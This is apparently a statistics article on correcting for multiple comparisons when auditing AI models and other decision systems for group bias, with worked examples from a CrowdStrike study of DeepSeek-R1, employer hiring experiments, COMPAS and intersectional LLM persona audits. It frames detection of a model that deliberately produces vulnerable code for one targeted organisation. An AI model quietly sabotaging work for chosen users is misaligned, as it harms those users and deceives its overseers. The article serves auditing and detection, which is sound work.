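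As $\beta$ approaches 1, the audit approaches the case of a single target, and the boundary approaches $r = 1$. To be detected, the target's shift must then be about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard errors, which is roughly the largest chance error among the non-target groups. About $m e^{-t^2/2}$ non-target groups have errors above $t$ standard errors, and a single target adds only one more group to that count. The extra group is noticeable only when $t is so large that chance errors hardly ever exceed it. Nearly all the useful evidence is therefore at the very top of the ranking, which the largest-gap test already uses.

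Several real effects can be detectable together even when each is too small to detect individually. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million tests of which 1,000 had real effects of 2 standard errors. The largest chance error in a million tests is almost 5 standard errors, so the real effects were hard to identify individually. Higher criticism scores still clearly separated the simulations with real effects from those without.

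These theorems describe the limit of very many groups. For 100 groups the boundary is 3.03 standard errors, but the power of the largest-gap test rises gradually across it, from 30% at 2.65 standard errors to 80% at 4.13. A better test might gain a little power in that range, but it could not identify the target much more often. If the auditor has no reason to suspect one organisation more than another, the best guess is the one with the most failures. With 253 answers per organisation, that guess is right only about half the time.

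### The CrowdStrike study with a correction

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 illustrates these corrections well because it covered 121 versions of the instruction and its most prominent result is close to the threshold. If the 27.2% for the Tibetan industrial control system comes from a single version, it represents 68 vulnerable programs out of 250.

Suppose first that the 19% baseline is exact and the 250 answers are independent. Chance would then produce 47.5 vulnerable programs on average, and 68 or more with a probability of about 0.001. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004, so 68 vulnerable programs narrowly miss significance, while 70 would have reached it. If none of the 120 versions had any effect, at least one would still produce 68 or more vulnerable programs in about 11% of such studies.

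With a baseline of only 250 answers, the standard error of the gap is 3.8 points and the p-value is again about 0.015, roughly 35 times the Bonferroni threshold. The Tibetan version would have needed a vulnerability rate of about 32% to meet that threshold.

CrowdStrike calls several deviations statistically significant but does not give the number of answers behind each rate, the test it used or any correction for multiple comparisons. It also omits most of the individual results, and Lawfare remarked that readers can only guess at some of the other figures for industrial control systems. The published list of wordings does suggest a design, however. It contains 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts and 9 places or political groups, with "none" counted as an option in each of the last two lists. Combining every context with every place or group gives 108 versions, and adding the 13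 organisations gives exactly 121. Under that design, only one version mentions no organisation, context, place or political group, so the baseline would indeed rest on 250 answers.

The five repeats of each task could strengthen or weaken the result. Every version used the same tasks, so comparing versions task by task removes differences in difficulty. If two answers to the same task correlate at one half, the standard error with the small baseline falls from 3.8 points to 2.7, and the p-value returns to about 0.001. That calculation assumes that mentioning Tibet affects all tasks about equally. But the 20 or so extra vulnerable programs could also come from just four tasks where the model switched from secure code on all five attempts to vulnerable code on all five. That would be weak evidence, because four tasks that were each equally likely to change in either direction would all get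 worse 1 time in 16.

Pooling could provide a much stronger test. Under the inferred design, Tibet appears in 12 versions with 3,000 answers in total, and the same 12 contexts without a place provide another 3,000 for comparison. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1 point. Pooling would also replace the tests of 120 versions with tests of eight places or political groups, so the Bonferroni threshold would rise to 0.006 and a pooled gap of 2.6 points would pass. CrowdStrike's significant results for Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong may come from a comparison like this. The Falun Gong result is harder to interpret because the model refused 45% of those requests. If that rate applied to each version, fewer than 140 programs per version would be left to score, and the tasks the model refused may differ from those it accepted.

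An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result was inconclusive. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tested two of the politically sensitive wordings and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. With 100 answers per wording, an uncorrected test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 40% of the time. A second attempt used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and also found no difference. If the true rates were the same there, it would have had about a 75% chance of detecting the rise, so it is stronger evidence. But the tasks and grading differed from CrowdStrike's, and in one of the experiments the judge rated 85% of the baseline code as vulnerable, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

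### The case against correcting

Ye Ji Kim, Peter Buto and colleagues, writing for the health-equity research programme Evidence for Action, object that corrections hide real inequities. They argue that when theory and earlier findings already point to a difference between groups, each comparison tests its own hypothesis, so the number of other comparisons in the study is irrelevant. They add that missing a real inequity can do more harm than reporting a false one. They cite the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who argued in 1990 that researchers never need to adjust for multiple comparisons, partly because it is implausible that chance explains every difference in a study.

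Their simulation shows that the problem gets worse as researchers divide people into finer groups. They generated 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. In each sample, a group of 100 had higher food insecurity than everyone else. The average p-value for that group was 0.02 without correction and 0.05 with Bonferroni. They then split the group into 70 Asian and Pacific Islander people and 30 Indigenous people without changing the size of the true difference. For the group of 70, the average p-value was 0.04 without correction and 0.13 with it. An analyst who applied the correction would probably have concluded there was no inequity.

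This is a good argument against automatic correction, but it applies poorly to an audit with an unknown target. Evidence for Action accepts correction for genome-wide studies, where researchers have no specific hypotheses and expect most of the tested links to be absent. An auditor who screens 100 organisations without suspecting any of them is in the same position. In the running example, an uncorrected audit produces on average 0.8 true flags and five false ones, so about one flag in seven is right, compared with about six in seven with Bonferroni. A p-value just under 5% is not enough to overcome the auditor's initial 1 in 100 chance of picking the right organisation, even though, as Rothman's argument implies, testing the other 99 doesn't change how the model treats that one.

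The simulation also shows that much of the low power comes from small samples. The comparison for the 30 Indigenous people had an average p-value of 0.17 before any correction, so an uncorrected test would usually have missed the difference too. Health researchers often cannot recruit more people from a small population, but an auditor can usually send the model more prompts. A result that fails a corrected test is not evidence of equal treatment. As Holm noted in 1979, the procedure limits the risk of claiming a difference that doesn't exist, but not the risk of missing a real one.

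An auditor who has reason to suspect some organisations can test them at a higher significance level without giving up the correction. The levels can differ because Boole's inequality requires only that they add up to at most 5%. Suppose the auditor suspects five of the 100 organisations, gives them half of the 5%, or 0.5% each, and divides the other half among the remaining 95. With 253 answers per organisation, the power to detect a target rises from 30% to about 52% if it is among the five suspects, and falls to about 25% if it is among the other 95. The auditor has to choose the suspects before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the uncounted comparisons that the correction was meant to account for.

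## False-discovery-rate control and the case of a single target

Bonferroni and Holm limit the probability of even one false flag. An auditor who plans to investigate every flagged organisation anyway may accept a few innocent ones, provided most of the list is right. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of mistakes on the list instead. If an audit flags $R$ organisations and $V$ of those flags are false, the false discovery rate is

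$$\text{false discovery rate} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false flags among all flags, where an audit that flags nobody counts as zero. If the model disfavours no organisation, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. If there are real targets, the false discovery rate is smaller than the family-wise error rate, and a method that controls only the false discovery rate can use a looser threshold.

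### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The method from the 1995 paper, now called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is still by far the most popular of its kind, according to *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025). The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th smallest with $\alpha k/m$. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags the $k$ organisations with the smallest p-values. With ten organisations and $\alpha = 5\%$, it might look like this:

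| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | No |

The largest rank that passes is the fifth, so the auditor flags the first five organisations. That includes the fourth, although its p-value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni and Holm would both flag only the first.

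The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If the auditor flags every organisation with a p-value of at most $t$, chance produces at most $mt$ false flags on average. If this flags $R$ organisations, the estimated share of false flags is $mt/R$. Setting that share equal to $\alpha$ gives $t = \alpha R/m$. In the table, a threshold of 0.025 would produce 0.25 false flags on average, which is 5% of the five flags. Because $t$ increases with $R$, each extra flag loosens the threshold for every other organisation.

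### The guarantee and its conditions

A short argument shows that the procedure works if the tests are independent. Take one organisation that the model serves normally, and let $K$ be the number of flags the audit would produce if this organisation's p-value were zero. The procedure flags the organisation exactly when its real p-value is at most $\alpha K/m$, and the list then has $K$ entries. Since $K$ depends only on the other organisations, the probability of a flag given $K$ is $\alpha K/m$. A false flag on a list of $K$ adds $1/K$ to the share of flags that are false, so the organisation contributes $\alpha/m$ on average, whatever $K$ is. Summing over the $m_0$ organisations that the model serves normally gives a false discovery rate of $\alpha m_0/m$, which is at most $\alpha$.

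The tests in an audit are seldom independent, because the organisations share tasks and a baseline, but the guarantee also holds under a kind of positive dependence. Lei (2026) explains in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that, for one-sided tests on normally distributed results, it is enough that no normally served organisation's result is negatively correlated with any other result. Shared tasks and a shared baseline usually produce positive correlations, so a one-sided swap test should satisfy this condition. However, the guarantee is only an average over audits, so a baseline that is low by chance can still produce a list full of normally served organisations.

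The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less safe with two-sided tests, which look for gaps in both directions. It can fail to control the false discovery rate when such tests are normal and correlated, contrary to what statisticians had believed for about twenty years. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, which GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes, where the rate exceeds 1.04% at a target of 1%. Lei then showed that, at a target of 5%, correlation can push the rate to at least 6.3% with two-sided tests and at least 8.1% with one-sided tests. The one-sided example needs negative correlations between the real effects and the rest. An auditor who compares each organisation with the average of all 100 creates negative correlations, but they are tiny, at about −0.01.

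With no assumption about dependence, the false discovery rate can be up to $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ times $\alpha$, which is 5.19 times $\alpha$ for 100 organisations. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, note that the known examples that reach this limit are far from normally distributed. They also prove a bound that does not grow with the number of tests, if correlations fade with the distance between tests in some ordering. This bound is little help to an auditor, because organisations have no natural order and the factors Shang and Guo calculate for a 5% target are around 15 when there are no real effects, well above 5.19.

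The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure removes the problem by dividing $\alpha$ by that factor. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) says this usually causes a substantial loss of power. For a single target, the procedure is a poor choice. The threshold for the first flag drops to about 0.01%, and power in the running example falls to 18%, compared with 30% for Bonferroni, which also holds under any dependence.

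### One target or twenty

When only one of 100 organisations is a target, usually no other p-value is small enough to pass. The target then has to meet the rank 1 threshold of $\alpha/m$, or 0.05%, which is also the Bonferroni threshold. The procedure is more lenient only if one of the other organisations has a p-value of at most 0.1%. This occurs in about 9% of audits and usually doubles the threshold. With 253 answers per organisation, the power rises from 29.5% to about 30.1%.

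The result is very different if the model serves many organisations at 15%, because each one that passes makes it easier for the others:

| Organisations served at 15% | Typical threshold | Power for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 54% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 68% |

With 20 targets, the audit flags about 11 of them on average, along with about half an innocent organisation. Bonferroni would flag about six.

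The CrowdStrike study of DeepSeek-R1 shows how a few other small p-values can make a result significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. If the baseline is exact, the p-value for the Tibetan control system is about 0.001, which narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold. It would pass under Benjamini–Hochberg if two other versions had p-values of at most 0.00125, but CrowdStrike published too few individual results for anyone else to check whether two did.

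A more sophisticated method of controlling the false discovery rate could not do much better at detecting a single target. When there is no target, any such method may flag an organisation in at most 5% of audits. A method that treats all 100 organisations alike can't flag the one with the smallest p-value much more readily than Bonferroni does without exceeding that limit. An audit with one target looks almost the same as an audit with none, since at least 99 of the 100 p-values come from chance in both, so there is no good reason to loosen the threshold.

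The 5% figure is also easy to misread when there is one target. The false discovery rate is then 4.95%, but that average includes the roughly two-thirds of audits that flag nothing, whose false share is counted as zero. Among the audits that flag something, the average false share is about 15%. An auditor with a single flag therefore cannot conclude that it is 95% likely to be right.

### The study of 108 US employers

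A large hiring experiment shows the difference between many targets and few. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different US county. They sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They also randomly varied other signals, including sex and age.

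Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after correction for sampling error. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and this gap had a larger standard deviation of 2.7 points.

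To decide which companies to flag, Kline and colleagues used q-values, a method that the statistician John Storey introduced in 2002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect assumes that every company might be innocent. Storey's method estimates the share of innocent companies, $\pi_0$, from the large p-values. Innocent companies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while discriminating companies mostly have small ones, so nearly all the large p-values should come from innocent companies. The estimate is

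$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,m}$$

for a cutoff $\lambda$ that the researchers choose from the data. For discrimination against Black applicants, the cutoff was 0.55. If no company discriminated, about 49 of the 108 would have p-values above that. The published estimate corresponds to 19, which gives $\hat\pi_0 = 19/(0.45 \times 108)$, or 39%. Some discriminating companies also have large p-values by bad luck, so 39% is an estimated upper limit on the innocent share, and at least 61% of the companies discriminate.

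The q-value of a company with p-value $p$ is the estimated share of false flags if the researchers flag that company and every company with a smaller p-value:

$$q = \frac{\hat\pi_0\, m\, p}{\text{number of p-values at or below } p}$$

A company's q-value is the smallest estimated share of false flags among all the lists that would include it. The researchers flagged a company as discriminating against Black applicants if its q-value was at most 5%, which produced a list of 23 companies. The largest q-value on the list was 4.7%, so they expected at most about one false flag. They put the chance of three or more at under 2%.

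At the 5% level, Bonferroni flags 2 companies from the researchers' published p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg flags 15, and q-values flag 23. Most of the gain comes from controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise rate, and the rest from estimating $\pi_0$. The list does not depend heavily on that estimate. When the researchers raised $\pi_0$ to 60%, the top of its confidence interval, they still flagged 20 companies.

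For gender, the same method flagged only one company, a clothing retailer that discriminated against men. Chance alone would have given about 5 companies p-values below 5%, and 14 had them, so some of the others were probably discriminating too. But by the estimated upper limit, as many as 83% of companies might not have been discriminating by gender. Kline and colleagues explain that more companies discriminate by race, so a company with a given p-value for race is more likely to be a real discriminator. The company ranked 23rd for race had a p-value of 2.6%, while a company that stood out alone for gender would have needed a p-value of about 0.06% to be flagged.

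The contrast between 23 and 1 somewhat overstates this effect, because the race tests looked only for discrimination against Black applicants, while the gender tests looked in both directions. Two-sided tests flagged 8 companies for race, which is the fairer number to compare with the 1 for gender. The gender count also depended on the use of t-tests to calculate p-values. Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels on the applications, flagged 8 companies for gender and 35 for race.

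The experiment tested companies for discrimination against a known group, whereas an audit of one AI model starts with a suspected discriminator and looks for the group it disfavours. The arithmetic is the same, with the experiment's 108 companies corresponding to the audit's 100 organisations. But the favourable result for race does not carry over, because it depends on at least 61% of the companies having a real gap. In an audit with one target the share is 1%, and estimating $\pi_0$ would relax the target's threshold only from 0.05% to about 0.0505%. With 20 targets, estimating $\pi_0$ would raise the power from 54% to about 57%.

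The gender result is therefore the closer parallel to the case of a single target. The clothing retailer was still flagged when the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 100%. It was the only company flagged, so its p-value must have been below the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/108$. A company that stood out less clearly would not have been flagged. But an auditor of a model can usually buy more answers, whereas Kline and colleagues could send each company only about a thousand applications.

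### When harmless gaps loosen the threshold

A longer list of real gaps is less useful when most of them are harmless and the auditor is looking for one deliberate target. For example, a model may fail more often on code for hospitals and banks because it attempts stricter and more complicated solutions there. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not distinguish such a gap from sabotage. Flagging either one counts as correct, and either one loosens the threshold.

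Suppose that 20 of the 100 organisations have a failure rate of 20% for harmless reasons, the deliberate target has a rate of 15%, and the other 79 have the normal rate of 10%. With 253 answers each, nearly all of the 20 are flagged, which raises the significance threshold from 0.05% to about 1.1%. The audit then flags the target 62% of the time instead of 30%. But it flags 21 organisations on average, and more than half of all audits flag at least one organisation that has no gap. With Bonferroni, that would happen in about 4% of audits.

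The target is also hard to pick out. Its gap is half the size of the harmless ones, so it usually comes near the bottom of the list, where the false flags are. The false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, so it can be low because the top entries are almost certain. In this example, an organisation whose p-value only just passes is a false flag about three times in four. Statisticians call this probability the local false discovery rate. An auditor who wants to accuse one organisation's supplier of sabotage needs that figure, because the average for the list is a poor guide to its weakest entries.

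The target's own results have not changed. The auditor would have had the same 62% chance of flagging it by testing every organisation at the 1.1% level. The procedure allows this looser level because the false flags are now a small share of a longer list. An auditor could even loosen the threshold on purpose by adding organisations already known to get worse service. If the auditor knows in advance which gaps are harmless, leaving those organisations out of the calculation brings the threshold for the target back to about 0.06%. If the auditor doesn't know, ranking the gaps by size doesn't help either, since the harmless ones may be larger.

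A regulator who objects to every gap, whatever its cause, wants the longer list from an audit. In the employer study, the 23 flagged companies were 21% of the sample and accounted for about 37% of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Choosing the same number of companies by the estimated size of their gaps would have accounted for only another 4% of the lost contacts.

### Flagging groups with empirical likelihood

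Two methods published in 2026 apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to audits of predictive models. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculate the p-values without assuming a particular distribution of scores. For each group, their method finds the most nearly equal weights on the observed results that would make the group's average gap equal to an allowed value. If the weights have to be very unequal, the data fit that value badly. The test statistic measures how unequal the weights are. In large samples it follows a known distribution, which gives each group a p-value for the auditor to use in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

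For answers marked only pass or fail, this calculation reduces to the ordinary likelihood-ratio test of a proportion, so it would change little in the running example. It is more useful for quality scores with a few extreme values, where standard tests can be unreliable in small samples.

The theorem that limits false flags assumes that the groups do not overlap and that the baseline is known, which together make the p-values independent. A swap test comes close to both conditions if each prompt names one organisation and the auditor has collected many baseline answers. Shared tasks make the results correlated, but the correlation is positive, and the one-sided procedure still limits false flags in that case.

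The researchers' own application satisfies neither condition. They tested COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and compared how often people rated high-risk in different groups reoffended. The method flagged African-American men under 25 as having a rate more than one point higher than that of white defendants, and women under 25 and white people over 45 as having rates more than one point below the average. The groups overlapped, and the researchers estimated the reference values from the same data. Comparing groups with an average that includes them can produce negative correlations, which Lei's one-sided counterexample requires. The theorem therefore does not cover these flags, though they may well be right.

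The simulation of false flags covered only two groups. The measured false discovery rate never exceeded 1.6%, against a target of 5%. With two tests, the p-value thresholds are 2.5% and 5%, so the simulation provides almost no evidence about the rate in a search of 100 groups.

### Allowing a tolerance

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, address harmless gaps more directly. The auditor decides beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and flags only groups whose gap is significantly larger. In their COMPAS data, the rate for African-American defendants was at least 2.5 points above the rate for white defendants, at 90% confidence, so an auditor would flag the group with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3.

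A tolerance stops small harmless gaps from loosening the threshold. It doesn't help with a harmless gap of 10 points unless the auditor tolerates 10 points, which would also treat the target's gap as harmless. It also reduces power. In the running example, a tolerance of 2 points leaves only 3 of the target's 5 points to detect. With 253 answers and one target, power falls from 30% to about 5%, and raising it to 80% takes about 2,085 answers per organisation instead of 664. But larger audits need a tolerance more. With 2,085 answers and no tolerance, even Bonferroni would flag an organisation with a harmless gap of 2 points about 40% of the time.

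The paper describes a strict test and two more sensitive ones meant for early warnings. The researchers compared them in simulated audits of 26 separate groups, with 1,000 observations in total, about 38 per group. The reference value was known, the tolerance was a quarter of a standard deviation and the target false discovery rate was 5%. When every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test produced a false flag in 5% of audits, and the two sensitive tests did so in 27% and 90%. The researchers had warned that the sensitive tests carry no guarantee when combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and an auditor should not use them to accuse anybody.

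As in the running example, power depended on the number of targets. When all 26 groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the strict test detected 29% of them. When only 13 did, it detected 19% of those, although each group's gap and sample size were the same. The more sensitive of the early-warning tests detected 58% of the 13, but about 16% of its flags were false on average, compared with 4% for the strict test.

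In every simulation of power, at least half the groups exceeded the tolerance, so Tang and colleagues never tested the case of a single target. A lone group among the 26 would have to meet a threshold of $0.05/26$, or about 0.2%. With the same gap and sample size, the normal approximation suggests that the strict test would find it only about 9% of the time.

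## Intersections of groups

A person has a sex, an age, a religion and a nationality, and a model may serve people with one combination of these traits worse than people with any one of the traits. A cell is a combination of two or more traits, such as a particular religion and caste. An auditor who tests cells has far more candidate groups than one who tests single traits.

### Counting the cells

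Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the groups that a European audit might have to cover. They assume three yes-or-no traits, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. The number of full combinations is the product, $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$. For pairs, the auditor multiplies the sizes of every two traits and adds up the results. If trait $i$ has $k_i$ values, that gives

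$$\sum_{i<j} k_i k_j = \tfrac12\left[\left(\sum_i k_i\right)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2\right] = \tfrac12\left(30^2 - 246\right) = 327$$

With the usual gap of 5 points, 80% power and a Bonferroni correction, the audit would need:

| Groups tested | Number | Answers per group | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 30 | 558 | 17,000 |
| Pairs | 327 | 766 | 250,000 |
| Full combinations | 2,592 | 943 | 2.4 million |

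The table assumes that each answer counts towards only one group. Designs that vary several traits at once can avoid this assumption. Himmelreich and colleagues left out age, and adding it in five bands would raise the number of pairs to 477 and the number of full combinations to 12,960.

### Fair on every trait, unfair on a combination

Testing only single traits is cheaper, but it can miss the problem completely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, yet it rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering. A smaller version with failure rates looks like this, if the four groups are equally large:

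| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| White users | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a real case with the same structure. Five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The evidence revealed no discrimination against women in general. The court would not let them sue as Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

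A target can also go undetected without any such balancing. Suppose a model fails 15% of the time for people with one combination of ethnic background and nationality, and 10% of the time for everyone else. If the auditor's data mix all twelve nationalities equally, the ethnic group's failure rate is only 10.4%. Detecting that difference takes about 32,000 answers, even if the auditor already suspects the group, compared with 253 when testing the specific combination. A swap test that names one trait at a time may do even worse, since the combination never appears in a prompt.

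Kearns and colleagues asked whether a computer could find the worst-served combination without checking them all. With $d$ yes-or-no traits there are about $2^d$ combinations, so 30 traits give more than a billion. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, since the same records can be used to check every combination and the number needed grows only in proportion to $d$. A group with unusually many failures is in effect a rule that predicts failures from traits. They proved that finding such a group is as hard as finding a good simple rule for noisy data, a problem called agnostic learning. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can always solve this problem, even when the rules are just "and" combinations such as "female and over 60".

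Hsu and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that the difficulty remains when the traits follow a normal distribution and a group consists of everyone whose weighted trait score exceeds some cutoff. They found an efficient method for cutoffs at the average, but every group then contains half the population, so the method cannot search for a small minority. In practice, auditors use shortcuts such as linear regression. Kearns and colleagues used one to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes and found some that were treated unfairly. The shortcuts are not guaranteed to find such groups, though, so a search that finds none does not rule them out.

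Auditors who buy answers from a language model are usually limited by the price of those answers rather than by computing time. A computer can check 2,592 failure rates almost instantly, but the 2.4 million answers needed to calculate them are expensive.

### Small cells in recorded data

An auditor who works from records of past decisions can't choose how many people are in each cell. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a rebuilt version of a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. Of their 790 test videos, only the 200 safe ones could be wrongly flagged. Of those, 142 were in Vietnamese, 46 were in English, and the software couldn't identify a language for the other 12.

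The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 videos whose language was unidentified and 4 of the 46 English ones, a gap of 8 points (p = 0.59). One more error among the 12 would have raised that group's rate by over 8 points. Subasi and Chudziak estimated the power of this comparison at about 11%, and reaching 80% would have required a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points. They divided the videos only by language, into three groups. Crossing language with even one other trait would have left a few videos in each cell.

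They found more by testing an earlier stage, where they could use all 790 videos. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of each video's text, and Vietnamese words break into more fragments than English words do. It read a median of 57% of the text for Vietnamese videos and 76% for English ones. The difference was still narrowly significant after correction. This shows that the classifier's input was unequal, but not that its decisions were.

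Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the test according to the size of the group. They use the normal approximation if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian test otherwise. The Bayesian test starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, updates on the data and draws many possible values of the gap between the group and everyone else. It flags the group if zero lies outside the middle 95% of those values. On real datasets, the common rule of flagging any gap above 10 points flagged some small groups on very weak evidence and missed a large group whose smaller gap was clearly real.

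No test can reveal much about a very small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if 90% of the population receives a negative decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before anyone can conclude that it is disadvantaged. All 35 would be rejected by chance with probability $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%, which is one side of a two-sided 5% test. Their procedure tests each group at its own 5% level, so an audit of many cells still needs a correction. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,592 cells, the minimum would rise to about 110 people.

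Kearns and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, so the audit doesn't need precise estimates for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. With a tolerance of 1%, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass.

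### Filling any cell with prompts

In a prompt-based audit, the auditor can write prompts for any combination of traits, so the limit is the number of combinations. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 10,000 fictional Indian personas from six traits: 3 gender identities, 5 ages, 4 sexual orientations, 6 economic classes, 6 religions, and 31 castes and communities. Each persona appeared in a short everyday scene, such as a queue at a public office. Each model rated every persona on 82 items from personality, anxiety and depression questionnaires, one item per prompt, giving 820,000 answers per model.

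The six traits form 971 pairs of values. Rahul and colleagues left out the 186 pairs of caste with religion because they assigned each persona a religion found in its caste, which left most of those pairs empty. They also left out 47 pairs of caste with class that had fewer than 50 personas, so the main audit tested 738 pairs. Those 47 were small only because of the design, which spread 10,000 personas over 186 pairs of caste with class, or about 54 per pair. A larger set of personas would have filled them. The audit could not test full combinations of the six traits because there are 13,680 of them, more than the number of personas, even counting only the caste and religion pairs that occur.

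An auditor can also test combinations of groups that make little sense. The personas included men described as lesbian, and that combination stood out in 11 of the 13 open models in the main audit. Rahul and colleagues point out that a flag there may reflect the model's response to the contradiction.

### Two biases that merely add

Rahul and colleagues show that a model can treat a combination of traits worse than either trait alone without having an intersectional bias, though many audits use this comparison to identify one. Suppose that, compared with a Hindu man, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two biases add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the Hindu man is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, which is more than 3 or 4, so the audit reports an intersectional bias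 even though the model has no additional bias specific to Muslim women.

More generally, let $u$ and $v$ be the shifts that the two traits cause, with $v$ the smaller one. If they only add, the combination's shift is $u + v$, and

$$\|u+v\|^2 - \|u\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2\,u \cdot v$$

This is positive unless the two shifts point strongly in opposite directions. If the shifts are equally large, the angle between them must be at least 120 degrees to avoid a false finding. The comparison can also miss a real interaction when two biases nearly cancel, because the interaction can leave the combination close to the average.

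Suppose a model fails 10% of the time for people with neither of two traits, 12% for people with only the first, and 13% for people with only the second. If the two biases add, it fails 15% of the time for people with both. Those people get worse service, and an auditor who cares about unequal service from any cause should report it. But the auditor should not conclude that the model singles out the combination. This distinction matters when the auditor is looking for a deliberate target or deciding what to fix.

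Comparing prompts before and after adding a second trait has a similar weakness. In one example from *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding "White" to prompts that already specified another trait lowered Claude 3.5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.118, while adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. Race alone could have caused that difference, whatever the first trait was.

### The additive prediction

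Rahul and colleagues compare each cell with what its traits predict separately. They fit a regression to all the personas at once, with a coefficient for every value of every trait:

$$\hat y = c + \beta_{\text{gender}} + \beta_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{orientation}} + \beta_{\text{class}} + \beta_{\text{religion}} + \beta_{\text{caste}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted set of answers for a persona. The regression has no terms for combinations, so any interaction ends up in the residual, the difference between the real answers and the prediction. A cell's score is the size of its average residual. Including all six traits keeps the effect of being poor from looking like an interaction in a cell that happens to contain many poor personas.

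Judging whether a score is larger than chance would produce requires artificial data that keep the effect of each trait and remove only the interactions. Each artificial dataset adds every persona's residual, with its sign flipped at random, to that persona's prediction. If two traits interact, the residuals of personas that share the same combination of those traits tend to have the same sign, and the random flips cancel them out on average. The procedure repeats this 2,000 times and uses the largest standardised score in each artificial dataset to control the family-wise error rate.

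Shuffling the identities among the personas instead would remove both the effects of single traits and their interactions, so it would test only whether identity matters at all. A cell whose two traits each carry a bias would easily give a significant result, even if the traits did not interact.

Rahul and colleagues compared the methods on 150 synthetic datasets with real trait effects and no interactions, where every flag is false. They then planted interactions of known size to see how many each method recovered:

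| Comparison | Artificial data | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trait alone | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
| Each trait alone | Flipped residuals | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive prediction | Flipped residuals | 0.09 | 84% |

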